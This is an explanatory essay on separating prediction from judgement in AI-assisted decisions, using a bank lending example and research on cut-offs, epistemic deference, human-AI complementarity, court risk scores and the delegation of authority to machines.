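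The 2018 result about attention matters most for delegation. It concerns a person who has formal authority over many kinds of case but judges each one less well the more of them they watch. That person does best by concentrating on the cases where hidden facts matter most and following the prediction in the rest. Suppose an officer has 300 files and time to read 40 properly. Reading a 41st would improve the decision on that file but make the officer read the other 40 slightly less well, so the officer stops. The machine then has what Agrawal and colleagues call "real authority" over the remaining 260 cases, including some that the officer would have decided better.

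Here the machine replaces the officer's judgement, although the officer has been neither lazy nor careless. The model also implies that when cases needing careful judgement become more common, the officer should delegate a wider range of cases to protect the time spent on the hardest ones.

### One prediction, three cut-offs

With the same payoffs, a bank that wants to maximise its average profit can calculate its cut-off. If p is the chance of default, lending pays when (1 − p) × £1,000 is greater than p × £5,000, which is when p is below 1/6, or 16.7%. The table shows what happens to the baker, whose chance of default is 12%, when the bank counts the outcomes differently.

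| What the bank counts | Lend below | The baker at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid loan earns £1,000, default loses £5,000 | 16.7% | Accepted: lending gains £280 on average |
| Default loses £9,000 instead | 10% | Refused: lending loses £200 on average |
| Default loses £5,000, and refusing a good borrower does £500 of harm | 23.1% | Accepted: lending beats refusing by £720 |

In the last row, refusing now costs the bank £440 on average, because there is an 88% chance that the applicant would have repaid. The bank therefore lends when (1 − p) × £1,500 is greater than p × £5,000. It refuses an applicant with a 20% chance of not repaying under the first two rows, but lends to them under this one.

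The model's estimate is the same in every row, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. The extra £4,000 in the second row could represent the bank's legal fees or the harm to a baker who defaults and loses a house. Concern for applicants can therefore raise or lower the cut-off, depending on whether one worries more about refusing people who would have repaid or about lending to people who won't.

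We can also work backwards from a cut-off to the values it implies. Anyone who sets the cut-off at a 10% chance of default is treating a default as nine times as bad as a repaid loan is good, even if they have never thought about it. A cut-off of 50%, which some software uses unless someone changes it, treats the two as equal. Whoever chooses the number, or leaves it unchanged, makes a judgement that applies to every later applicant.

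Engineers sometimes build these weights into the model's training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on chest X-rays, counting a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, any chance of pneumonia above 1% justifies acting. Training the model with this penalty produced worse results, even when the errors were scored with the same weights, than training it only to predict and applying the weights afterwards. The same was true on a standard image-recognition benchmark. The paper's explanation is that the heavy penalty inflates every prediction of pneumonia, so the model gains less from learning to tell the cases apart.

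Another reason to keep prediction and judgement separate is that when a model is trained to weight some errors more heavily than others, its output is no longer the patient's probability of having the disease. If a missed case of pneumonia counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, even a perfectly trained model would show 50% for a patient whose real chance of pneumonia is 1%. A doctor who reads that as even odds mistakes somebody else's judgement about how bad each error is for a fact about the patient.

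### Choosing what to predict

The choice of what to predict can be harder to see than a cut-off, which is a visible number, because people make that choice before the model predicts anything.

In the best-known case, American hospitals used a commercial program to pick patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected automatically. The researchers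 calculated that removing the gap in illness would raise that share to 46.5%.

More accurate predictions of cost would not have fixed the problem. Moving the cut-off would not have fixed it either, because the patients were ranked in the wrong order. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, the bias fell by 84%.

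Whoever chose to predict cost had judged, perhaps without noticing, that what the system would spend on a patient was close enough to the patient's need for care. A bank makes the same kind of choice when it defines a default. If the model predicts which borrowers will fall 90 days behind, it treats a baker who pays late after roadworks and then clears the debt the same as one who never pays. Agrawal and colleagues leave the choice of what to predict out of their model and list it as a subject for later research, so even a complete set of payoffs would not cover everything people decide before a prediction is made.

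### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used "judgement" in a broader sense in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he contrasted it with "reckoning". Reckoning is the calculation computers excel at, in which they manipulate representations without any stake in what those represent. Judgement is deliberation by someone who is committed to the world being represented, takes responsibility for getting it right, and gives up a tidy description when it doesn't fit. Smith argued that neither the AI methods of the time nor their proposed successors would produce judgement in this sense.

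By this standard, much of what the economists call judgement could be reckoning. Once the bank has its £1,000 and £5,000 figures, a spreadsheet can find the cut-off, and an officer who applies it without considering anything else is reckoning too. Nothing in a table of payoffs shows that the table has left something out. Smith's kind of judgement begins when the officer suspects that the file no longer describes the bakery and goes to find out about the roadworks.

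An AI agent could also telephone the council and ask about roadworks. Smith would presumably reply that the agent doesn't care whether it has understood the baker's situation. That may be true, but the baker mainly needs somebody to check. Caring matters most when nothing in the instructions prompts the check, and experimenters can test whether an agent would check in such cases without settling what it cares about.

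Judgement can also mean setting preferences, such as deciding whether the £500 of harm to refused borrowers should count, or checking output, such as noticing that an agent estimated the bakery's income for May because a page was missing. Different people can do these two things, since the bank's board could set its preferences without reading any applications, and an accountant could check the figures without having a view on whom the bank should lend to.

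Forecasts about the future of human work often fail to separate prediction from judgement. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that the human role should move towards specification, verification and oversight. Specification largely means saying what one wants, and verification means checking whether one got it. They find this shift in experiments but barely in labour-market data.

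### Does predicting leave the judging to people?

A decision needs judgement as well as a prediction, as the three cut-offs show. A popular argument combines this point with weaker claims that AI only predicts, that only people can judge, and that people will therefore still do the judging.

Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that prediction is all that machine learning does. This may still be defensible in a technical sense, since a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. But what it predicts can itself be a judgement. If a model forecasts what an experienced officer would say about the baker's application, its output is both a prediction and a judgement about whether the bank should lend.

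The economists point out in their conclusion that whenever a person overrides the machine because of a hidden cost, the override becomes data. With enough examples, the machine can learn when such costs arise, so prediction replaces judgement. They expected three obstacles: some events are too rare to learn from, privacy keeps some data out of reach, and workers may sabotage the training of a machine meant to replace them.

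A system can also learn the preferences behind people's choices. Suppose a bank's officers have usually approved applicants with up to a 15% chance of default and refused those above it. Software could infer that they treat a default as about 5.7 times as bad as a repaid loan is good, and apply that ratio to a new product they have not considered. The officers would not need to state this preference or even be aware of it.

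However, different preferences can lead to the same choices. A cut-off of 23.1% fits an officer who puts the harm to a refused borrower at £500 and the cost of a default at £5,000, but it also fits one who ignores the harm and thinks a default costs £3,333. If the bank found that defaults really cost £9,000, the first officer would move to 14.3% and the second to 10%. Their past decisions would be identical, so software that learned from them could not determine which officer to follow. It would also copy the officers' prejudices as well as their good judgement.

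People sometimes have no settled preference for a system to learn. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper on human participation in automated work, points out that people in design, science and policy often begin with partial or conflicting ideas of what would count as success. They work these out along the way, so a system that learned only from their first request would miss what they later came to want.

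The 2019 model was based on the assumption that only people can judge. The stated reason was that AI had no way to work out a utility function, the scale of better and worse outcomes, that "resides with humans". People now ask AI what to do. A baker can describe the business to a chatbot and ask whether to take the loan. If the chatbot advises against it because debt would be stressful, it has given weight to the baker's peace of mind, although the baker may never have mentioned it. That weight came from training and from whatever the system inferred about the baker, and perhaps nobody considered how much peace of mind should count for this person.

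Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept part of this in a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025). They divide judgement into noticing something worth starting or improving and knowing which action suits a given situation, and they write that generative AI provides aspects of both. Even if the baker is the final authority on what the baker wants, and so has a right to correct the machine, the machine can still supply the first answer, or the only one.

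Even if machines could never judge, people might not either. The officer with 300 files leaves 260 to the score, and a manager may never look at the cut-off that came with the software. Someone must have set the weights in some form, but it may have been a programmer who had never heard of the bank. The argument therefore shows that an estimate doesn't contain the values needed to act on it, but not that anyone at the bank will supply them.

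Agrawal and colleagues have a better reason to expect people to stay involved. Full automation requires somebody to fix the judgement in advance, while a person using a tool can adapt it to each case. Better tools make that flexibility more valuable, so they may make full automation less attractive. In support, they point out that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its telephone switching completely, and that retail banking employed more people after cash machines arrived. These precedents are encouraging, but a cash machine cannot adjust its judgement to a new kind of customer, and if AI agents can, people will have less of an advantage over full automation.

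### The time it takes to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make this objection in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most mental work.) They expect machines to take over both parts of judgement, by exploring possibilities and simulating what would happen. They think human time for checking the results will remain the scarce resource. A person who can recognise good work from one agent may be unable to do so for a hundred agents at once.

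Suppose a loan officer needs 20 minutes to check each application that an AI agent has prepared. In an eight-hour day, the officer can check 24. That is 8% of the applications if the agents prepare 300 a day, and less than 1% if they prepare 3,000. More computing power will let the agents prepare more applications, but the officer will still be able to check only 24 a day.

In the model, a task is safe to automate only if it passes two tests. The machine must cost less than a human worker, and checking its work must cost less than the firm is willing to spend. The cost of checking is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time the truth takes to come out and divided by the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, whereas a bad five-year loan can look fine for years. Experience helps people to spot trouble early, but if experts' wages rise faster than their speed,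 expert checking gets more expensive as well. (Catalini and colleagues also worry that automating junior work will leave fewer people who know how to check.)

People can check a machine's answer without understanding how the machine reached it, just as mathematicians can verify a proof that they could not have found. But checking can also be harder than producing. Chemists could make thalidomide before anyone could establish its long-term side effects. A machine's refusal of a loan is especially hard to check, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

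An obvious solution to the shortage is to have machines do the checking. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Richard Hill (2026) asks what would happen if this became very cheap. (He is not the Hill who denies that programs make decisions.) He starts from Jev, which its maker, TypeSafe AI, sells as a fast and inexpensive way to score, sort and verify. A firm that used to inspect 10% of its transactions could inspect all of them, or check each proposal against twenty criteria instead of three.

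Adding checks does not increase assurance proportionally, though. Hill cites a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes. If the checkers share mistakes with each other, or with the system they are checking, their agreement is weak evidence. Catalini and colleagues give the same warning about using AI to verify AI.

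Cheap machine checking would still relieve some of the shortage. But once a check becomes measurable, as when software must pass an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, which machines can do. Human verification is whatever remains, so the claim that it will always be the limit is partly true by definition. The 2018 paper has a similar weakness, since it defines judgement as an intervention that nobody can describe to a machine. We cannot predict from either definition how much work will be left for people, because that depends on how quickly machines learn to make checks they cannot make now.

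Banks whose agents produce more than their staff can read are nonetheless short of checking time today, but this limits only one of the two activities called judgement. Catalini and colleagues themselves list settling conflicts between values as a separate human role. An officer with unlimited time could confirm that the baker's accounts are complete and that 12% is a fair estimate. But to say whether refusing the loan was a mistake, the officer would also need to know whether the bank counts the £500.

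## Support: using a machine's output as evidence or advice

A loan officer who has time to read the baker's file must still decide how much weight to give the model's 12%. The officer can treat that figure as evidence, as advice or as an authority.

If the officer treats the 12% as evidence, it is weighed alongside the accounts and a supplier's reference, and its weight depends on how well such estimates have matched what borrowers later did. Advice already includes some of that weighing. A recommendation to refuse depends on a cut-off that somebody chose, so the officer needs to know whether the bank shares the values reflected in that cut-off, as well as whether the estimate is accurate. It is hard to judge either from a bare "refuse", because the baker may look risky or the cut-off may just be strict.

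An officer who treats the software as an authority lets its verdict take the place of their own reasons. They refuse the baker because the software recommended refusal, and they no longer weigh the accounts or the roadworks. An officer who would never depart from the verdict has let the software replace their judgement, even if they chose to defer to it.

### Reasons that replace other reasons

To explain orders and laws, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea that some reasons replace others. Suppose two shopkeepers ask an arbitrator who may park in their shared yard, and the arbitrator hears both sides and rules for one of them. If the loser ignores the ruling because of arguments the arbitrator has already heard, there was no point in asking. Raz's pre-emption thesis generalises this by treating an authority's order as a reason to act that replaces some of a person's other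 reasons instead of being weighed against them. Orders normally deserve to be treated this way if people would act more in line with the reasons that apply to them by following the orders than by deciding for themselves.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the thesis to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that an authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons and is "not simply added to them". The main argument for this view is about track records. Suppose a tool diagnoses a condition correctly in 90% of cases and a doctor in 70%. A doctor who always follows the tool is right 90% of the time. If the doctor overrides it in a fifth of cases, chosen without any special insight, that falls to 86%. Overriding helps only if the doctor is right more often than the tool in the cases they override.

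McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, accepts that there are authorities over belief but doubts that they exercise authority merely by believing something. For Raz, authority is a power that people exercise through acts such as giving orders, normally in order to give others a reason. Holding a belief is not such an act. Someone may be wise to copy a neighbour's gardening methods, but the neighbour has not told them to do anything. McMyler sees less difficulty when the neighbour tells them what to plant. A credit score seems closer to the neighbour who is merely copied, since the model does not aim to give anyone a reason. But a bank that instructs its staff to follow the score exercises authority over them in Raz's ordinary sense.

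McMyler also questions whether one reason for belief can exclude another. An order can give a soldier a reason not to act on their own view of the situation, but it is harder to see how an expert's opinion could stop an X-ray from being evidence. A defender of pre-emption could answer that the X-ray is still evidence, but that the expert has already taken it into account, so a patient who adds it again counts it twice.

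Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises a problem for pre-emption that is most serious when the person and the authority already agree. Suppose a doctor has concluded from the symptoms that a patient is ill, and a reliable tool then gives the same result. Pre-emption requires the doctor to stop relying on the symptoms and believe the diagnosis only because of the tool. The doctor would then understand the case less well than before. If the tool never had access to the symptoms, the doctor would also be discarding a reason to be more confident.

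The rival view is that people should weigh all their evidence, including the authority's opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends a version of it for machines. He argues that the usual objections to pre-emption apply with more force to AI, because many systems give no reasons that a user could check and show no hesitation when they are wrong. Users may also assume that such an accurate system must already have considered whatever they know. Lange's user defers to a reliable system by default, but withholds or reconsiders that deference in four situations:

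- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In everyday use, this is closer to pre-emption than Lange suggests, because the user defers whenever none of the four exceptions applies, as Zagzebski would recommend. But Lange's user has to keep looking for exceptions, and could not do that after setting all other reasons aside. The output is still support by the test used for the loan officer, because the user would decide differently if they had a good reason to.

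### Can a machine be an authority?

Zagzebski's definition allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority, so a machine could be one. Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify but few do now, because a system needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Medical imaging tools with a narrow purpose and rigorous clinical testing come closest.

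Ferrario, Termine and Facchini disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They use virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character, to argue that AI systems cannot be experts and have at most weak authority in some contexts. They therefore reject a duty to rely on a system just because it is highly accurate. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori respond to a similar argument by Boisseau. They reply that the comparison with experts requires only that AI be a possible source of authority and trust, not that it be an expert. They also see no reason why a scientific instrument could not also be an expert.

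This dispute is partly about words, since nobody in it denies that an accurate tool gives its user a reason to change their mind. The remaining disagreement is over whether users may stop thinking about their own reasons, which depends partly on what they can check. Karlan points out in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* that a reader who doubts a book's conclusion can examine its argument, but an opaque algorithm offers nothing comparable. Users can check the arguments a chatbot gives, but those arguments may not be what produced its answer.

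Rejecting pre-emption does not free people to ignore better-informed sources, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people would still have towards those sources. Lange's later paper, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, starts from the fact that patients will treat a chatbot's answers as reasons whether or not they should trust them. He proposes giving each answer weight in proportion to the system's demonstrated reliability. We can calculate that weight for a diagnostic tool whose error rates are known.

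### A flag and a sign

Suppose 10% of the patients in a clinic have a certain condition. A tool flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Out of 1,000 patients, the tool flags 90 of the 100 who have the condition and 90 of the 900 who do not. So the chance that a flagged patient has the condition is 90 out of 180, or 50%.

The clinician then notices a sign that is three times as common in people with the condition (60%) as in people without it (20%). If the sign is independent of the flag, 54 of the 90 flagged patients with the condition will have it, along with 18 of the 90 without. The chance that the patient has the condition is now 54 out of 72, or 75%. The patient's odds start at 1 to 9, the flag multiplies them by nine to give 1 to 1, and the sign multiplies them by three to give 3 to 1.

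But the clinician may have noticed the sign only because of the flag. Someone who expects to find a shadow on a scan may see one in 60% of flagged patients, whether or not they are ill. Then 54 patients with the condition and 54 without it appear to have the sign, and the chance that one of them is ill is still 50%. A clinician who raises their estimate to 75% has counted the flag twice, once as the tool's result and once as their own observation.

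What a clinician finds on a scan can still count as evidence when a tool's flag prompted them to look. If the flag leads them to a real shadow that the tool did not use, the shadow is additional evidence. How much a sign adds depends on how much more likely it is in flagged patients who have the condition than in flagged patients who do not. If half of flagged patients have the condition, and the sign is only 1.5 times as likely in those who have it because the tool and the clinician are partly responding to the same feature, then a flagged patient with the sign has a 60% chance of having the condition.

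This calculation also supports both sides of the dispute over pre-emption in part. A clinician who always defers to the machine stays at 50% even when the sign is independent evidence, while one who always adds their own impression becomes overconfident when it isn't. Choosing between these policies requires knowing how much the clinician's impressions add.

Doctors make both kinds of mistake. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. In the example, a clinician who multiplies the odds by three instead of nine for the flag, and wrongly treats the sign as independent, still reaches the correct 50% because the two errors cancel out. If the same clinician does not see the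 sign, the estimate falls to about 14%, although the right answer is still 50%.

Real flags can be much weaker than the one in the example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Patients with an alert were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient, compared with five times as likely to have the condition for the flag in the example. Frequent weak alerts can also lead staff to stop responding to them.

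### When a person and a machine do better together

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as the team having a smaller loss, a measure of error, than both the person and the machine. This is a stricter standard than helping the person. If a tool that is right 90% of the time raises a doctor's accuracy from 70% to 85%, it has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have made fewer mistakes by using the tool alone.

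Complementarity requires that the person and the machine know different things or make different mistakes, and that the team can use those differences. Suppose each answers the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the machine is right on 20 and the person on 10. Alone, the machine scores 80 and the person 70.

Someone who always knew whether to believe the machine or their own first answer would score 90. Someone who tossed a coin over each disagreement would score 75 on average, which is worse than using the machine alone. To beat the machine, the person has to pick the right answer in more than two-thirds of the disagreements, which is hard for someone whose first answer was wrong in two-thirds of them.

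The team can sometimes do better still when the answer is a number. If a baker expects to sell 120 loaves, a program predicts 100, and the baker actually sells 108, the average of the two guesses, 110, is closer than either.

### The experimental record

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest analysis from before the spread of current language models. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

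The averages conceal a great deal of variation:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | *g* |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from set options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work) | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the second and third rows. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right only 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. A person made the final choice in more than 95% of the systems they analysed,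 so the outcome depended heavily on this ability.

Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. Their results were positive, but three experiments are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

These results alone do not justify removing the weaker partner. Organisations may not know beforehand which one is weaker, and the law may require a person. The experiments also measured things like accuracy and speed, which leave out much of what a bank or hospital cares about. The benchmark is also slightly too hard, because it uses whichever partner scored higher in each experiment, and that partner sometimes scored higher by luck.

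An update by the same team covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, with small samples checked by hand. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

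Dividing the work between person and machine was associated with better results on both measures this time, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These correlations come from very different studies, so they are more useful for suggesting experiments than for setting design rules. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of which probably tested outdated models.

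In a trial, physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who could use it. Margondai and colleagues, who report the trial, take it as a direct observation of the pattern in the 2024 analysis.

One possible remedy is a software rule that chooses between the person's answer and the model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested several such rules with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet. On one dataset of 717 items, Gemini was right 48.8% of the time, Sonnet 53.4%, and people without help 46.1%. No rule did better than the model it used, though some tied with it. Accuracy would have reached 66.3% with Gemini and 70.4% with Sonnet if the rule had picked the right answer whenever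 either the person or the model had it. People were therefore right on many items that the models got wrong, but the rules could not reliably identify those items.

Complementarity does sometimes appear. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which a standard mathematical method for ordering stock fed its results to a language model, a person, or both in turn. The average score was 0.534 with both, compared with 0.484 for the better of the other two arrangements, a gain of about 10%. One possible explanation is that a person can change a suggested order of 100 units to 110, which may be easier than working out whether a yes or a no is mistaken. However, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that experiments typically fail to find complementarity, despite a large theoretical literature on how to achieve it.

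### Judges with risk scores

Courts are a long-running test of machine support outside the laboratory. More than 60% of Americans live in places where judges receive risk scores, according to a 2019 estimate that Liu and colleagues cite. The scores estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and judges can ignore them.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence, nearly all of it American, on tools that predict whether a person will offend or abscond. Most of these tools use older statistical methods instead of machine learning. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine factors. The predictions are better than chance but far from certain. One measure of accuracy is the probability that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who offends or absconds than to a randomly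 chosen person who does not. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, and studies of six pretrial tools found scores between 64% and 73%.

The review separates three things that may influence a judge. Both the judge and the tool have the recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. Only the judge sees others, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge also picks up noise, including the defendant's manner and the judge's own tiredness. In the medical example, the second kind of information is the independent sign and the third is the shadow that the clinician only expected to see. (Direct comparisons between the tools and unaided judges have given mixed results.)

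Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Some courts adopted the scores during wider reforms, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scores from that of the reforms.

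The first randomised trial in the field, in Dane County, Wisconsin, covered 1,891 cases and found no significant difference in wrongful leniency or wrongful severity, as measured by reoffending. When the tool's recommendation was available, decisions matched it about 70% of the time. The court might have made some of those decisions anyway, so this figure does not measure the tool's influence.

The trial may also have underestimated how much the scores could affect decisions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, explain that only one judge took part and saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time, but rely on it more if it came with every file. Their model and simulations show how the design could have distorted the result,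 but not that it did.

Overriding a score is sometimes right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges used information that added something to the score, and were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse also used information beyond the score, but they were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which did little to predict how those people would behave.

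### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of felonies. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk offenders in prison, and the scores came with recommendations to give them other punishments instead. Judges did not have to follow these recommendations.

A 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The longer and shorter sentences roughly offset each other. Stevenson (2021), summarising the study for a lecture, noted no net fall in imprisonment, although judges had been told explicitly that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population.

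Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the recommendations. Judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac interpret this pattern as a sign that judges had other objectives. A judge may accept the score as evidence that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but reject it as advice, because the judge thinks someone so young deserves less punishment.

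Racial differences in how judges departed from the recommendations are harder to defend in this way. Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may have been one reason. Stevenson also found racial disparities in the scores, so following the scores more closely would not necessarily have treated Black defendants fairly.

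Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending, roughly the trade-off the legislature had asked for. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned some of them because of dangers that weren't in the record, the increase in reoffending would have been larger than the simulation found.

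## Replacement: giving a machine the authority to decide

The Virginia simulation assumed that judges always did what the score recommended. A legislature could make this happen by letting the software decide some cases on its own, as a bank lets its system approve small loans. That would be delegation, because the legislature would set the limits of the software's authority and could revoke it.

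### Delegation and abdication

A bank delegates lending decisions to a machine when it leaves the machine to judge cases that no one has decided in advance, for example by having it approve loans of up to £5,000 to businesses that it predicts will repay. An officer who works out repayments on a calculator delegates nothing, because the result does not settle whether to lend. Software that turns away everyone under 18 does not involve delegation either, because whoever adopted that rule decided every such case in advance. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make a similar distinction in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper. They exclude jobs simple enough for a subroutine, and they argue that splitting work into parts is delegation only when authority and responsibility are handed over with the parts.

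Abdication means giving up the power to take back the authority to decide. A bank could do this openly, by signing a contract that binds it to the system's decisions for ten years, or it could drift into it. Suppose the bank keeps the right to switch the system off, but has dismissed the loan officers who could assess a business's accounts, and nobody has reviewed the refusals since spring. A software update then makes the system refuse every bakery that applies. If the bank would not notice, or could not have people decide those applications within a few days, it has abdicated, even though its board could still vote to end the arrangement. The test concerns future cases, so a bank that can't undo a loan already made has still only delegated if it can stop the system from making more.

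### Authority in name and in fact

A right that nobody can use is what economists call formal authority without real authority. In Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, formal authority is the right to decide and real authority is effective control over decisions. (They use "delegation" more strictly than most people, for a transfer that the principal cannot overrule.)

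In their model, a principal and an agent have to choose one of several projects, or none. At least one project would be a disaster, so somebody who knows nothing about them does better to pick none than to guess. The agent investigates and recommends a project. The principal may investigate too, and if she learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. If she learns nothing but the agent's aims overlap with hers, her best move is to approve the recommendation, because any other project might be the disaster. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could have said no.

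If the principal becomes informed about a case with probability E and the agent with probability e, the agent has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases. A manager who fully investigates 30% of applications, using software that has an informed recommendation for 90%, leaves the software in control of 63% (0.7 × 0.9). If her workload doubles and she can investigate only 15%, the software's share rises to 76.5%, without any change in the rules about who decides. In this sense, the officer with 300 files left the machine real authority over 260 of them. Urgency also increases the agent's real authority. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished and usually have to accept it.

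*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to organisations, points out that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off on the final decision.

The agent in the 1997 model has private interests, such as perks or an easier workload. Software has no such interests, but its target can still differ from the bank's aims. The hospital program had a similar problem because it predicted cost instead of illness.

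In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to ask what happens when a machine gets formal authority as well. Either an officer or a machine makes the final decision, and the other advises. The machine finds the bank's best option with probability E, without effort. The officer finds an option with probability e, which depends on how hard the officer chooses to look. The officer's favourite option is worth only a share α of the best option to the bank. If the best option is worth B, the bank can expect eαB + (1 − e)EB when the officer decides, and EB + (1 − E)eαB when the machine does.

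Suppose B is £100, α is 0.8, and the officer is just as happy with the machine's choice as with their own. Suppose too that looking harder gets steadily more tiring. Under one simple formula for how tiring it is, the officer finds an option in a share 1 − E of cases.

| Machine finds the best option in | Officer finds an option in | Bank expects if the officer decides | Bank expects if the machine decides |
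|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100% of cases | £80 | n/a |
| 40% of cases | 60% of cases | £64 | £69 |
| 80% of cases | 20% of cases | £80 | £83 |
| 100% of cases | No cases | £100 | £100 |

The machine in the second row leaves the bank worse off than having no machine, whether the officer or the machine decides, because the officer's reduced effort loses more than the machine adds. An officer who liked the machine's choices less would put in more effort, but only while they had the final say. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may do best with a less reliable machine than it could build. It may even want one biased against its staff's preferences, so that they work to avoid leaving decisions to it. The model leaves out bonuses for effort, which a real bank would probably try first.

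### The terms of a delegation

Legislatures have long handed decisions to expert agencies, such as those that regulate medicines or power stations. These agencies know more than the legislatures that created them and the courts that review them, and they may drift from their purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from American administrative law. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and on questions of major importance it must be very explicit about the powers it is delegating. Agencies must consult the public before making rules, consider the whole record, and give their true reasons rather than justifications thought of afterwards. A court can check all this even if it cannot tell whether the agency's science is correct.

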